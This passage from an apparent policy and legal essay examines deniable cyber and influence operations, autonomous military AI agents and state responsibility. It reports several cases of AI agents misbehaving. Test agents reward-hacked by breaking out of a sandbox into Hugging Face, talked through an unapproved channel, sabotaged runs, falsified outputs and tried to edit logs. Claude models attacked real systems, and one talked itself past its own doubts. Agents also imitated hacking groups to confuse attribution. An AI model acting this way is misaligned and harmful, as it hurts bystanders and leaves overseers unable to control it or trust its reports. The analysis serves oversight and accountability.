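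A Pentagon review began in late 2021 and intensified after the Stanford researchers published their report. It concluded that the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, had done a poor job of hiding the accounts' origin, and that military leaders had too little control over their contractors. A senior defence official told Reuters that the review also found other political and social messages that were "many, many leagues away" from any acceptable military aim, but would not describe them. The Pentagon withdrew parts of Esper's order, required commanders to work closely with US diplomats in the countries concerned, and restricted messages aimed at whole populations. In February 2024, General Dynamics IT won a $493 million contract to continue providing secret influence services.

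There is no public record of what Congress was told about the campaign. The defense committees should have heard about it in their quarterly briefings, but as with Stuxnet, their silence is little evidence either way. Even an accurate briefing could have misled them. "Countering Chinese disinformation about COVID in the Philippines" would have fairly described the original aim without mentioning the posts about vaccines.

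The Philippine authorities got a fuller public answer. The Diplomat's *Philippine DOH Wants Answers on US ‘Anti-Vax’ Influence Campaign* (2024) reported that the health department wanted the US campaign investigated, and a Philippine Senate committee opened a hearing. In a document dated 25 June 2024, the Pentagon conceded that the campaign had been "misaligned with our priorities".

Whether it was also unlawful is uncertain. In 2021 the United States took the position that a state may violate international law if it coercively interferes with another's ability to protect its people's health. The Department of Defense's *DOD General Counsel Remarks at U.S. Cyber Command Legal Conference* repeated this but acknowledged that lawyers have not settled what counts as coercion. Lies about a vaccine may not qualify, because they make a government's work harder without forcing it to do anything.

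### Effects that overseers can and cannot measure

People without access to classified information learned a good deal about what Stuxnet did. Security companies counted the infected computers and analyzed the worm's code, and international inspectors saw Iran removing centrifuges. A committee with technical staff could have compared these findings with what the president had approved. For most cyber operations, the committee would need the agency's logs, because outsiders rarely see what states do in other countries' networks.

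Technical damage is only part of an attack's effect. Logs may show that a server went down but not whether the attack discouraged its owner, and Ravert criticises the "defend forward" strategy for having no clear measure of success or failure. But a committee told that a server was disabled can at least find out whether it was, and what else stopped working.

Overseers have less to check in an influence operation. The vaccine accounts had tens of thousands of followers between them, but Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether any refused a vaccine and died as a result. By June 2021, only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, against a target of 70 million. But many Filipinos had distrusted vaccines since a dengue vaccine scare several years earlier, and many distrusted China because of its conduct in the South China Sea, so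 no one can say how much the American posts contributed. Likes and shares are a poor guide, because a person who reads a rumour and skips a vaccination appointment leaves no trace on the platform.

It is also unclear who saw the posts. US law forbids the military from aiming such campaigns at Americans, and Reuters found no evidence that it had done so, but the posts were public and many people in the United States read Tagalog.

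The posts are the only part of an influence operation that overseers can easily check. The Pentagon's contractors and the platforms both had them. A legislator who had read a few dozen in the summer of 2020 could have seen that the US military was discouraging people from getting vaccinated during a pandemic, even without knowing how far the posts had spread.

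## What can autonomous cyber and influence agents do, and how far can operators predict them?

AI agents can now do most of the work of breaking into a network themselves, whereas Stuxnet followed rules its makers had fixed in advance and people wrote the posts about Chinese vaccines. A Chinese state group has used AI agents for espionage, according to the company whose model it used, and the US Army wants to buy agents to carry out attacks. In 2026, agents that AI companies were testing also broke into real organisations' systems that nobody had told them to access.

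### What the US Army has, and what it wants

Army Cyber Command runs the Army's defensive and offensive cyber operations. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of nearly a dozen soldiers and civilians under a colonel, to build agents for particular jobs such as data engineer or exploitation analyst. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the task force first trains the agents in a sandbox, an isolated test environment where people check and retrain them. Over time it lets them work inside the Army's part of the Defense Department's network.

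Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in October that a person still supervises all of this work. Ceder (2026) reported in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that every team of agents checks in with its human team daily, and that a board inside the command decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. Eubank also said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that pace, an agent would do about three months of a person's work between daily check-ins.

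Eubank said the command uses AI both to attack and to defend networks, but his reported remarks don't make clear whether an agent has ever operated inside a foreign network. The Army's other announced project, Project Griffin, is defensive. It is meant to produce agents that read data from the Army's network sensors and act against intruders automatically. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that one Army official worried about having "a bunch of agents roaming around" that an adversary could attack. In October the Army picked Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology to support the project (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*).

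Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, revealed documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, a plan for which Army Cyber Command asked contractors for agents that would move through networks on their own, "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". The main focus is offensive missions, according to a question-and-answer document for the companies, and neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily or permanently, or deleting it. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* adds that the agents would copy themselves from device to device like a worm, report back as little as possible, and destroy themselves when finished.

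The programme's public web page states that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight" and work in air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. Published slides from a June event show the software landing on a laptop and making copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Army and its partner organisation chose one company on 8 October, after receiving 65 proposals, but had not yet written the contract. The slides give about 23 November, six months after the start of work, as the planned date for a prototype. The Army probably missed that date, because it had no contract in place by mid-October.

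The agents that Army Cyber Command is known to run do narrow jobs under supervision, mostly on its own networks, while the agents it wants to buy would work on other people's networks with very little supervision. Eubank expects the command to reduce the guardrails on its current agents "incrementally" as it learns. Less supervision raises a problem described by one of the experts Stanciuc cites, who said the target "may well be hit" but asked "what path will it take?"

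### What other states have done

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported the best-documented case of a state using agents. In mid-September 2025 it noticed a group, which it attributes to the Chinese state, using Claude to try to spy on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms a handful of successful intrusions.

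Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen credentials and sorted the data it took by intelligence value. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack and deciding which data to take. In one typical sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

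Anthropic inferred that share from the pace and volume of requests and did not publish the underlying data. It could see only what the group did with Claude, so the operators may have done other work by hand. Even if the true share was lower, the operators kept for themselves roughly the decisions that an overseer would most want a person to make.

The operators based their decisions on reports from the model that frequently overstated its findings and occasionally included made-up ones. Some reports listed credentials that did not work or presented publicly available information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check every result. In espionage, these errors mostly waste time, because a password that does not work gives no access. In sabotage they would be more serious, because an officer who approves the next step after spending a few minutes reading the agent's own summary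 might approve an attack on the wrong machine.

Other groups now work in a similar way. In September 2026 Anthropic described misuse that it had disrupted over the previous eight months. It found that criminals and state-backed hackers were giving AI large portions of their attacks to carry out, and that people often supervised the attacks instead of carrying them out themselves (Reuters, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). One group, whose methods matched those of the Russia-based hackers Midnight Blizzard, used AI at nearly every stage of its operations against Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic targets, according to Reuters reporter Jayaprakash. CyberScoop reported that a Russian-aligned espionage campaign involved more than 20 organisations.

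### Influence agents

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also covers influence operations, and WDBO, a Florida radio station, reported that the users the company had caught included state-sponsored groups spreading propaganda. A propagandist who uses a model to write posts is not necessarily running an influence agent, which would also decide what personas to create, whom to answer and what to try next based on which posts spread.

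Such an agent would make an old kind of influence operation cheaper, but not necessarily effective. The pro-American accounts that Twitter and Meta removed in 2022 published many posts but attracted little attention. An agent can produce many more posts, but the operation still depends on people reading them.

Operators would also find an influence agent harder to test than a cyber agent. A cyber unit can test an agent on a copy of a network, but it has no equivalent way to test how an agent would interact with the Philippine public. If the agent answers people individually, it will respond to remarks that no official foresaw with text that no official has read. If a commander told it to reduce trust in Chinese medical aid and judged it by how widely its posts spread, it might well spread rumours about vaccines. Military staff and contractors did this in 2020 without AI, so a commander could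 hardly call that outcome unforeseeable, even though nobody could have predicted the individual posts.

### An unexpected route to the goal

OpenAI saw an extreme example of an unforeseen route in July 2026 while running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. The test has 898 tasks, taken from real weaknesses in popular software. When its designers published it in May, the best model had solved 157 tasks and the second best 120, according to *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI later said that only 198 tasks remained unsolved by any model after many attempts. Because that figure pools the attempts, it isn't directly comparable with the May scores, but the figures suggest that the models were improving quickly.

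OpenAI ran the test in an isolated environment and turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It intended the models to attack the software it had given them. Instead, OpenAI (2026) disclosed, they reached the internet, inferred that the answers might be on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke in to get them. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets on Hugging Face's live site and downloaded four private code repositories.

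Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. It reconstructed more than 17,000 events but could not tell which model was responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, and told Hugging Face the next day.

Researchers call this "reward hacking", which means getting a good score without doing the task as its designer intended. OpenAI found no sign that the models were pursuing any goal beyond getting the answers. The agent in the invented case did something similar on a smaller scale when it used the hosting company's administrator account. In both cases, the agents pursued their assigned goal and harmed someone the operator had not considered.

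The behaviour followed a pattern, though. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another while looking for ways to cheat. Agents were also more likely to join in when OpenAI let them work on a task for longer. Even if operators cannot predict the route an agent will take, they may therefore be able to predict that it will look for a strange one when it has a very hard goal and plenty of time. Deniable operations against well-defended targets will often meet both conditions.

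Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and benchmarks had already indicated that leading models could carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face, though not that Hugging Face would be the victim. Whether anyone should have expected the attack therefore depends on how specific the expectation has to be.

### A different reading of the task

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs for anything similar. It found six runs in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. All six were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must find secret information hidden on another machine. Anthropic had told the models that everything was a simulation with no internet access. But the internet was available because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that ran the test environment,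 and nobody had told Claude where it could and could not look.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three different models behaved:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** was looking for a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, and it got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run, its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real. It carried on every time, and in two of the runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
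- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company that Claude had not been looking for, and Claude used the credentials it obtained there to go further. Early in the run it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but it then talked itself into believing that it was in a simulation.
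- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it found evidence that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, it stopped without anyone telling it to.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. That view has considerable merit, because the models did the task as they understood it, and they misunderstood it partly because their operators had told them something untrue. But operators of secret operations also get facts wrong. An officer might tell an agent that everything at a certain address belongs to a militant group when some of it belongs to a clinic. It then matters what the agent does when it finds patient records. In these incidents, one model ignored evidence that it had been misinformed, one explained the evidence away, and the newest acted on it and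 stopped. Anthropic cautions against concluding from three cases that newer models behave better.

The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is a poor guide to real operations. Most of those runs never came near a live system, while an attack agent would work among live systems all the time.

Less dramatic misreadings have also affected governments. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders after Anthropic told it to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The site marked the tip as spam. The research lab Transluce also reported that AI agents made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada in May and June. Transluce thought the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but would not attribute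 the attempts to the company with confidence. If an intelligence agency's AI agent strayed in the same way, its government might have to explain to an ally an attack it never ordered.

### Agents that affect one another

OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox with its own task. The agents were not supposed to communicate, but they found a way to leave each other messages. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI models, investigated with OpenAI's cooperation and examined about 1,300 transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used this message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

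The transcripts show the agents dividing up work in a way nobody designed. Within hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had posted. One agent passed its work to another that had the same task and a larger budget. Some deliberately failed their tasks by ending their own runs so that the others could learn how the scoring worked. A single agent found credentials for Hugging Face and later worked out how to get data from it. Within hours, hundreds of others were using its method.

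OpenAI attributes this partly to training. It had taught its models to work together through an approved tool, and it believes they carried the habit over to unapproved channels. OpenAI also had warnings. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, and an internal team saw some of this activity around the end of that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, and they advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI concedes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not see why the messages mattered.

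The episode means that testing one agent is not enough for a cyber unit. ECHOTRIBBLE's agents would copy themselves across a network, so a commander who starts one could soon have dozens, and one agent's mistake might spread to the rest as quickly as the method for entering Hugging Face did. Defenders are building agents too, as Project Griffin shows, and an attacker cannot rehearse against those agents beforehand.

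### Are people and ordinary malware more predictable?

Deniable operations surprised their commanders long before AI agents existed. CIA officers sent machine guns to plotters in Chile without asking the official in charge, the Pentagon had too little control over the contractors who ran its fake accounts, and the NotPetya malware spread far beyond its target. An AI agent that usually does what its operator meant might be an improvement on that record.

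Some people also think that calling the agents unpredictable excuses their operators too easily. At a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December 2026, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, said that the Hugging Face incident and others like it "trace back to human decisions", because people had built the sandboxes, handed out the credentials, set the objectives and supervised the runs. Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that Representative Maxwell Frost, a Democrat who wants stricter rules than Chilson does, argued that companies that leave gaps in their own systems cannot use the excuse that their models are too unpredictable to control.

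The evidence mostly supports Chilson. OpenAI's staff saw the message board in June and let the test continue, and Anthropic's models would probably have stayed offline if the instructions had listed which systems were in scope. But his argument only shows who took the risk, not who chose Hugging Face, because no person did. With the machine guns in Chile, investigators could find the officers who had sent them and ask why.

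Operators can also reduce the uncertainty considerably. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI also found that its automatic system for reviewing agents' actions would have flagged many of the dangerous ones. A military could copy much of this, for example by giving the agent a narrow list of permitted targets and having a second program check each action against it. But it could not keep the model's tendency to avoid hacking, because the agent's task is to hack. In that respect, an attack agent would resemble OpenAI's test models more than ChatGPT.

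Tests may not predict how an agent will behave on a real target. The research model in Anthropic's third incident behaved better once it judged that its target was real, but a model could also behave well in a sandbox and worse outside it. Eubank's command releases its agents gradually and keeps checking them. This seems sensible, but it is easier to do on the Army's own network than on an adversary's.

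Eubank said in October that none of the command's agents "have strayed to this point". That may be true, but how much it shows depends on how thoroughly anyone has checked. The earliest Anthropic incident dated from April, and neither the company nor the two victims it could reach had noticed anything before the July review. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it identified all three incidents within two days of starting.

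That speed is the best argument for keeping full logs, provided the agents cannot alter them. Greenblatt reports that more than 96 of the transcripts, over 7 percent, contained outputs that agents had deliberately falsified, although the cases the investigators saw were easy to spot. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, which is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's finding unless the two describe different records. The investigators found that some agents had tried to edit the original transcripts afterwards, but found none that had succeeded. An ECHOTRIBBLE agent that reported as little as possible from inside an air-gapped network, and then destroyed itself, might leave its operators with hardly any log to search.

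## Can an agent's actions be traced to a state and to a responsible official?

After the outage in the invented case, the water utility's government would have to link the intrusion to a group of hackers, show that the group's acts legally count as a state's, and identify the official responsible for them. AI agents probably make the first task harder and hardly change the second. The third was already difficult, and agents make it harder, because personal responsibility usually depends on what people knew and intended.

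### How investigators recognise a hacking group

Investigators mostly identify hackers by comparing a new intrusion with old ones. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in connection with NotPetya. Malik and colleagues list as evidence that the malware reused a password-stealing routine and disk-wiping code from the group's earlier operations, and that its servers overlapped with those from a 2016 intrusion at the World Anti-Doping Agency. Each clue is weak alone, since other hackers can copy code or rent the same servers, but together they are fairly convincing.

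Groups also have habits, such as how they steal passwords or move between machines. MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of the techniques each known group favours. Some groups already try to avoid recognisable habits. The hackers behind Volt Typhoon, a campaign inside American infrastructure that the US government attributes to China, mostly used tools they found on their victims' machines, and Malik and colleagues rate the technical evidence against China as weak.

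An agent could blur these habits further, because the model picks many of the techniques itself. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents built on one model, Claude Opus 4.6. (An APT, or "advanced persistent threat", is a skilled and usually state-backed hacking group.) Each agent had instructions to imitate one of five groups (three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean), based on that group's page in MITRE's catalogue. It then attacked a simulated network for about five and a half hours, while a second AI agent with a 30-minute head start defended the network.

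One network was modelled on a technology company, and the other on a healthcare provider and a government agency with stronger internal barriers. The researchers also tried two defending models, for 20 runs in all. The attackers took over between 2 and 12 machines in every run on the company network. On the other network, the defences held or the attack stalled in every run but one, in which the attacker got into two machines after the defender's session had ended.

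The attacks were similar, which is the more interesting result for attribution. According to Balassone and colleagues, all 20 began by scanning the network, listing its services and guessing passwords, whichever group the agent was imitating. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, the agents also hijacked the defender's security tool and sent commands through it, a method that none of the five profiles describes. The groups' distinctive methods appeared only later, in the runs where the agent got far enough to use them.

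The researchers conclude that defenders could not use the early stages of an attack to tell the groups apart, and that almost anyone with access to a good model could now frame a foreign intelligence service. They base the second conclusion on the finding that 55 to 80 percent of the techniques the agents used on the company network appear in the official profile of the group they were imitating.

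That figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the profiles are long and include common methods. An agent told to imitate nobody might also have scored well, and none of the 20 runs tested this. The researchers did not ask human analysts to say who was responsible. They acknowledge that the agents used only 4 to 34 percent of the relevant techniques in the profiles, and that the results bore "little resemblance" to the groups. The agents wrote no custom malware, the kind of evidence that helped identify the makers of NotPetya.

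The first conclusion is better supported, but only for groups that use the same model. Every attacker ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in the same software framework, so some similarity was to be expected, and other models might behave differently. The company network's security tools also had default passwords, which may explain why so many agents hijacked the same tool.

Other evidence suggests that attribution will remain possible. Balassone and colleagues report that Google's threat researchers linked malware that uses language models to write code during an attack to APT28, one of the three Russian groups in their experiment. The company that hosts a model may also hold evidence that victims cannot see, including the account, the instructions and the times of use. Anthropic uncovered the 2025 Chinese espionage campaign because the attackers were using its model. Hugging Face could not tell which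 model had broken into its systems in July 2026, but OpenAI could recognise the break-in as its own test.

A capable state can avoid leaving such records by running a model on its own computers. One of the two defending models in the experiment was built to run this way, and an attacking model could do the same. Hosting companies' logs will therefore help most against criminals and less careful governments. A company working for its own country's military is also unlikely to volunteer its logs to the victim.

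Even when investigators accuse the right state, it can claim that somebody else's agent copied its habits. Because such imitation is now easy, outsiders who cannot see the secret intelligence behind the accusation will find that claim harder to dismiss than they did in 2020.

### When an agent's act counts as a state's

Once investigators have identified the group, the legal question is fairly simple. The main rules are the articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. A state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches its obligations under international law. Four articles on attribution matter most for AI agents.

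| Article | Who acts | When the act counts as the state's |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | An organ of the state, such as a military unit or intelligence agency | Whatever the organ's function or rank |
| 5 | A body outside the government that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority | When it acts in that capacity |
| 7 | An organ or empowered body that exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions | When it acts in its official capacity |
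| 8 | Any other person or group | When it acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control |

The cyber unit in the invented case is an organ of its state, so Article 4 applies. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, argues that autonomy can make the facts harder to establish but does not make legal attribution harder. A military unit's operation is attributable to its state whether or not the unit could have anticipated the consequences, so it does not matter that the officer had never heard of the water utility.

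A government would gain little by arguing that Article 7 covers only people and institutions that exceed their instructions, and that a program is neither. If the agent is a tool, the state is responsible under Article 4 because its unit used the tool. Article 7 makes the state responsible for disobedient soldiers, so it would also be responsible if the agent is treated like one. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016), a law review article on autonomous weapons, reaches the same result by either comparison. According to Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), UN talks on AI weapons have also reaffirmed that states remain responsible for the AI they deploy in armed conflict.

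The government has a better argument about breach. The International Law Commission says in its commentary that ignored instructions may be relevant to whether the state broke an obligation, even though they do not affect attribution. States also disagree about which obligation a cyber operation might break. France and the Netherlands, among others, say an operation inside another country's networks can violate its sovereignty. Britain said in 2018 that no such rule exists, so it would ask whether the operation was a coercive intervention or a use of force. Schmitt thinks Britain is wrong. On the British view, though, the utility's government could prove who caused the outage and still struggle to show a breach, because an accident is hard to describe as coercion.

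Claiming that an agent's actions were unforeseen is also a weak defence. Article 23 excuses a state if an unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to meet an obligation. But the excuse fails if the state's own conduct helped cause the situation, or if the state had "assumed the risk" of it. The security agencies have published warnings about agents, so a state that released one could hardly claim that it had not assumed the risk.

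#### Proxies and contractors

A state that gives an agent to criminals or rebels is harder to hold responsible, because Article 8 then applies. In the leading case, on American support for the Contras in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that the United States was responsible for its own planning and support, but did not attribute everything the Contras did to it. Attribution required "effective control" of the particular operation. Malik and colleagues note that even financing and equipping the Contras, choosing their targets and planning the operation as a whole were not enough.

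The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later preferred a looser test of "overall control" in the *Tadić* case. The International Law Commission observed that the tribunal was judging individuals' criminal responsibility and had to decide which rules of war applied, so the case did not directly concern state responsibility.

Suppose an intelligence service gives a criminal gang an AI agent, money and a list of banks, and the agent shuts down a hospital. Under the Nicaragua test, the victim would have to show that the service directed or controlled the operation that hit the hospital, and the service may truthfully reply that it did not know the operation was under way. The victim could argue that the service directed the operation through the instructions it wrote into the agent, and that the gang only launched it. No court appears to have ruled on that argument.

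Under the August 2026 White House memorandum, two American officials must give written approval for each hacking operation by a private company. Those approvals look like instructions under Article 8, so an operation that stays within them should count as the state's. If the company's agent exceeds them, the state's responsibility may depend on whether the company exercises governmental authority under Article 5. If it does, the United States is also responsible for the unapproved actions, because Article 7 applies to such bodies. Article 7 does not apply to groups that fall only under Article 8, so a government has some reason to describe its hackers as ordinary contractors.

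### What must a commander have known?

State responsibility leads to a claim against a government, but a domestic overseer also wants to know which official took the decision. Malik and colleagues propose treating the identification of that official as a separate level of attribution, though this is not an established legal test. With NotPetya, as with Stuxnet, the technical evidence is strong, but no public record shows who authorised the attack.

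International criminal law has the most detailed rules on when superiors answer for acts they did not choose. It covers only a short list of grave crimes, and war crimes require an armed conflict, so a peacetime outage at a water utility would not qualify. The United States has also not joined the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. But the rules show what a court might demand as proof, and they could apply if an agent shut down hospitals during a war.

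An officer who starts an agent does something like giving an order. The leading judgment on how much risk a person giving an order must foresee is *Prosecutor v. Tihomir Blaskic* (2004), in which the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) heard the appeal of a Bosnian Croat commander. The appeal judges held that "knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice", according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Tihomir Blaškić*. The person must be aware of a "substantial likelihood" that a crime will follow. An officer who knew only that agents occasionally stray would not meet that standard, but one who knew that this agent usually attacked neighbouring systems when its target was well defended might.

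Command responsibility is a different doctrine, which applies to superiors who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Article 28 of the treaty, reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, covers a military commander who knew, or "should have known", that forces under their effective control were committing or about to commit crimes, and who failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. The Yugoslav tribunal was more lenient to superiors. It asked whether the superior had information "sufficiently alarming" to justify further inquiry, as quoted by the Case Matrix Network. Malik and colleagues apply the "however low" sentence to command responsibility, but the judges wrote it about ordering, though the judges also rejected a negligence standard for superiors.

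The main obstacle to holding a commander responsible for an agent's actions is the lack of an underlying crime, whatever the commander knew. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) points out that a commander can be responsible only for a subordinate's crime, and a machine cannot form the intent that a crime requires. Crootof adds that a commander cannot punish a machine and may be unable to stop one that acts faster than people can react.

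Even if a court got past that obstacle, it would still have to decide what should have put the commander on notice. Crootof argues that a weapon's general unpredictability cannot be enough, since commanders would then be permanently on notice about human soldiers too. Human Rights Watch asked whether one robot's unlawful act would put a commander on notice about every robot of the same make. For agents, the case for yes is fairly strong, because copies of one model resemble each other far more than two soldiers do. A commander who knew that a model had broken into a bystander's systems in testing, and who gave it a similar task without new limits, would have little excuse for not foreseeing another break-in.

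The standard for holding civilian superiors responsible is also higher. *Forms of responsibility in international criminal law* explains that the "should have known" test is for military commanders, while a civilian superior must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them. In the United States, the choice of the CIA or the military to run an operation already determines which committees hear of it. In a country that has joined the treaty, a similar choice could also affect how easily a court could convict the person in charge.

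Crootof accepts that a person is still guilty if they program a weapon to commit a crime, or recklessly deploy in a city a weapon that cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. The case is harder when everybody took reasonable care and the agent still did something terrible. The lawyer Geoffrey Corn has suggested holding the officials who buy a weapon responsible for failures they could have foreseen when they reviewed it. Crootof regards this and similar ideas as forms of criminal negligence liability, and would rather reserve criminal punishment for people who are morally guilty.

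People escape punishment for wartime mistakes even when humans make every decision. The Pentagon, for example, punished nobody for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the law professor Kevin Jon Heller, concedes that such accountability gaps exist but argues that nobody should accept them as inevitable.

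### Making the state pay

Crootof proposes holding the state liable for "war torts" instead of looking for a criminal. A war tort would be a serious violation of the laws of war for which the state owes compensation, whether or not anyone intended it. For autonomous weapons, Crootof wants strict liability, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. The model is the change in accident law after the Industrial Revolution, when machines began accidentally injuring large numbers of strangers. States can afford to pay, and they decide which weapons to buy and how to test them, so liability might make them more careful.

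Crootof's main example is Iran Air Flight 655, which the American warship *Vincennes* shot down over the Strait of Hormuz in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By Crootof's account, the ship's Aegis combat system had mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, and the crew authorised the shot despite data suggesting the plane was no threat. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families but never admitted fault. Crootof concludes that governments may be more willing to accept a duty to pay than to accept blame.

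In a second article with the same title, Crootof (2022) extended the idea to harm that is lawful but unintended. This would help the utility's government with the weakest part of its case, because it would not have to prove a breach. But the proposal is for armed conflict, and even there it works badly for deniable operations. Everyone knew whose missile had hit the airliner, whereas a government that is denying an operation cannot openly compensate its victims. A payment from the treasury also does not show which official took the risk.

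### Denials that need not be believed

Cormac and Aldrich argue that states do not always expect others to believe their denials, and British practice supports this. In 1964 British officials distinguished "untraceable" operations, in which nobody could prove Britain's involvement, from "deniable" ones, in which there might be reasonable evidence of it but ministers thought it politically feasible to deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations. Britain was then running a secret campaign against Egyptian interests in Yemen. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, knew who was in charge of it and sent them a Christmas card.

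An unconvincing denial can suit both sides. If a government admits an attack, its victim may feel obliged to retaliate, but if it stays silent, the victim can choose whether to. Cormac and Aldrich cite the dozens of Russians who died fighting American-backed forces in Syria in February 2018. Neither government said much about it publicly, and the crisis passed. Russia has also used ambiguity against NATO, whose members must agree on what has happened before they can respond together. In *Crisis of Secrecy*, de Buchet (2025) argues that better attribution has strengthened NATO's response, and that Russia now exploits operations that everyone can identify but Russia refuses to acknowledge.

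If this is right, agents' effect on forensic evidence matters less than it first appears, since governments already deny operations that investigators have traced to them. Cormac and Aldrich warn that operations conducted through ambiguity and rumour are hard to control, and that the resulting confusion can increase the general risk of conflict. Agents may matter more for their effect on this risk, because an operation adds to the confusion when its own operator cannot predict where it will spread.

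### "The agent did it"

Agents also give governments a new alternative to denying or admitting an operation. A government can admit that the agent was its own but deny that anyone intended the agent's actions.

A state that offers this excuse to other countries concedes that it was involved, which is often the hardest thing for the victim to prove, and under Articles 4 and 7 the excuse is no defence to attribution. A government would therefore probably use it only after a flat denial had failed. It might still be worth using, because a victim that can call an attack an accident has less reason to retaliate. The excuse could prevent a war if it were true, though a false one would work nearly as well.

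Blaming the agent is more useful to officials at home than abroad. Some scholars whom Cormac and Aldrich review see deniability mainly as a way for senior officials to disclaim knowledge and punish "rogue elephants" for exceeding their orders. When prosecutors charged Poindexter, his lawyers argued that Reagan had approved what he did. An agent cannot accuse its superiors in this way, and investigators can use its log to contradict them only if somebody kept it. But officials who blame the agent may be telling the truth, as the invented case showed.

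The usual reply is that people should answer for choosing to deploy the agent. Malik and colleagues likewise base responsibility on the decision to authorise. The rule on assumed risk in Article 23 rests on much the same idea. An official who releases something unpredictable has accepted what it may do, just as a person who keeps a tiger is responsible for the harm it causes.

New rules could bring back the excuse that an agent exceeded its orders. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a treaty that would make states responsible for their autonomous cyber weapons. A state would escape responsibility, however, if it showed that the system scored well enough on the paper's measure of human control and that the harm came from an action outside the system's "programmed operational parameters". Under Article 7 of the Articles on State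 Responsibility, a state cannot use this excuse for an officer who exceeds his orders.

The reply works well against states, but against individuals it settles only who took the risk, not how much blame they deserve. An officer who tested the agent on a copy of the network, listed the permitted targets and kept a way to stop it took far more care than one who typed in a goal and left the agent unsupervised. To tell them apart, an overseer would need to know what the officer had been told about the agent and which precautions were available.

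It can also be unclear who chose to deploy the agent. In the invented case, the head of government approved the operation, but the officer decided to use an agent, somebody else had bought it, and another official may have ruled that it could work unsupervised. Each can blame another. The head of government may not have known that an agent would carry out the operation. If the authorisation record does not mention the agent, the rule that deployment is the accountable act makes the officer accountable, several ranks below the person who ordered the covert action.

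## Would the existing US rules work for an operation run by an agent?

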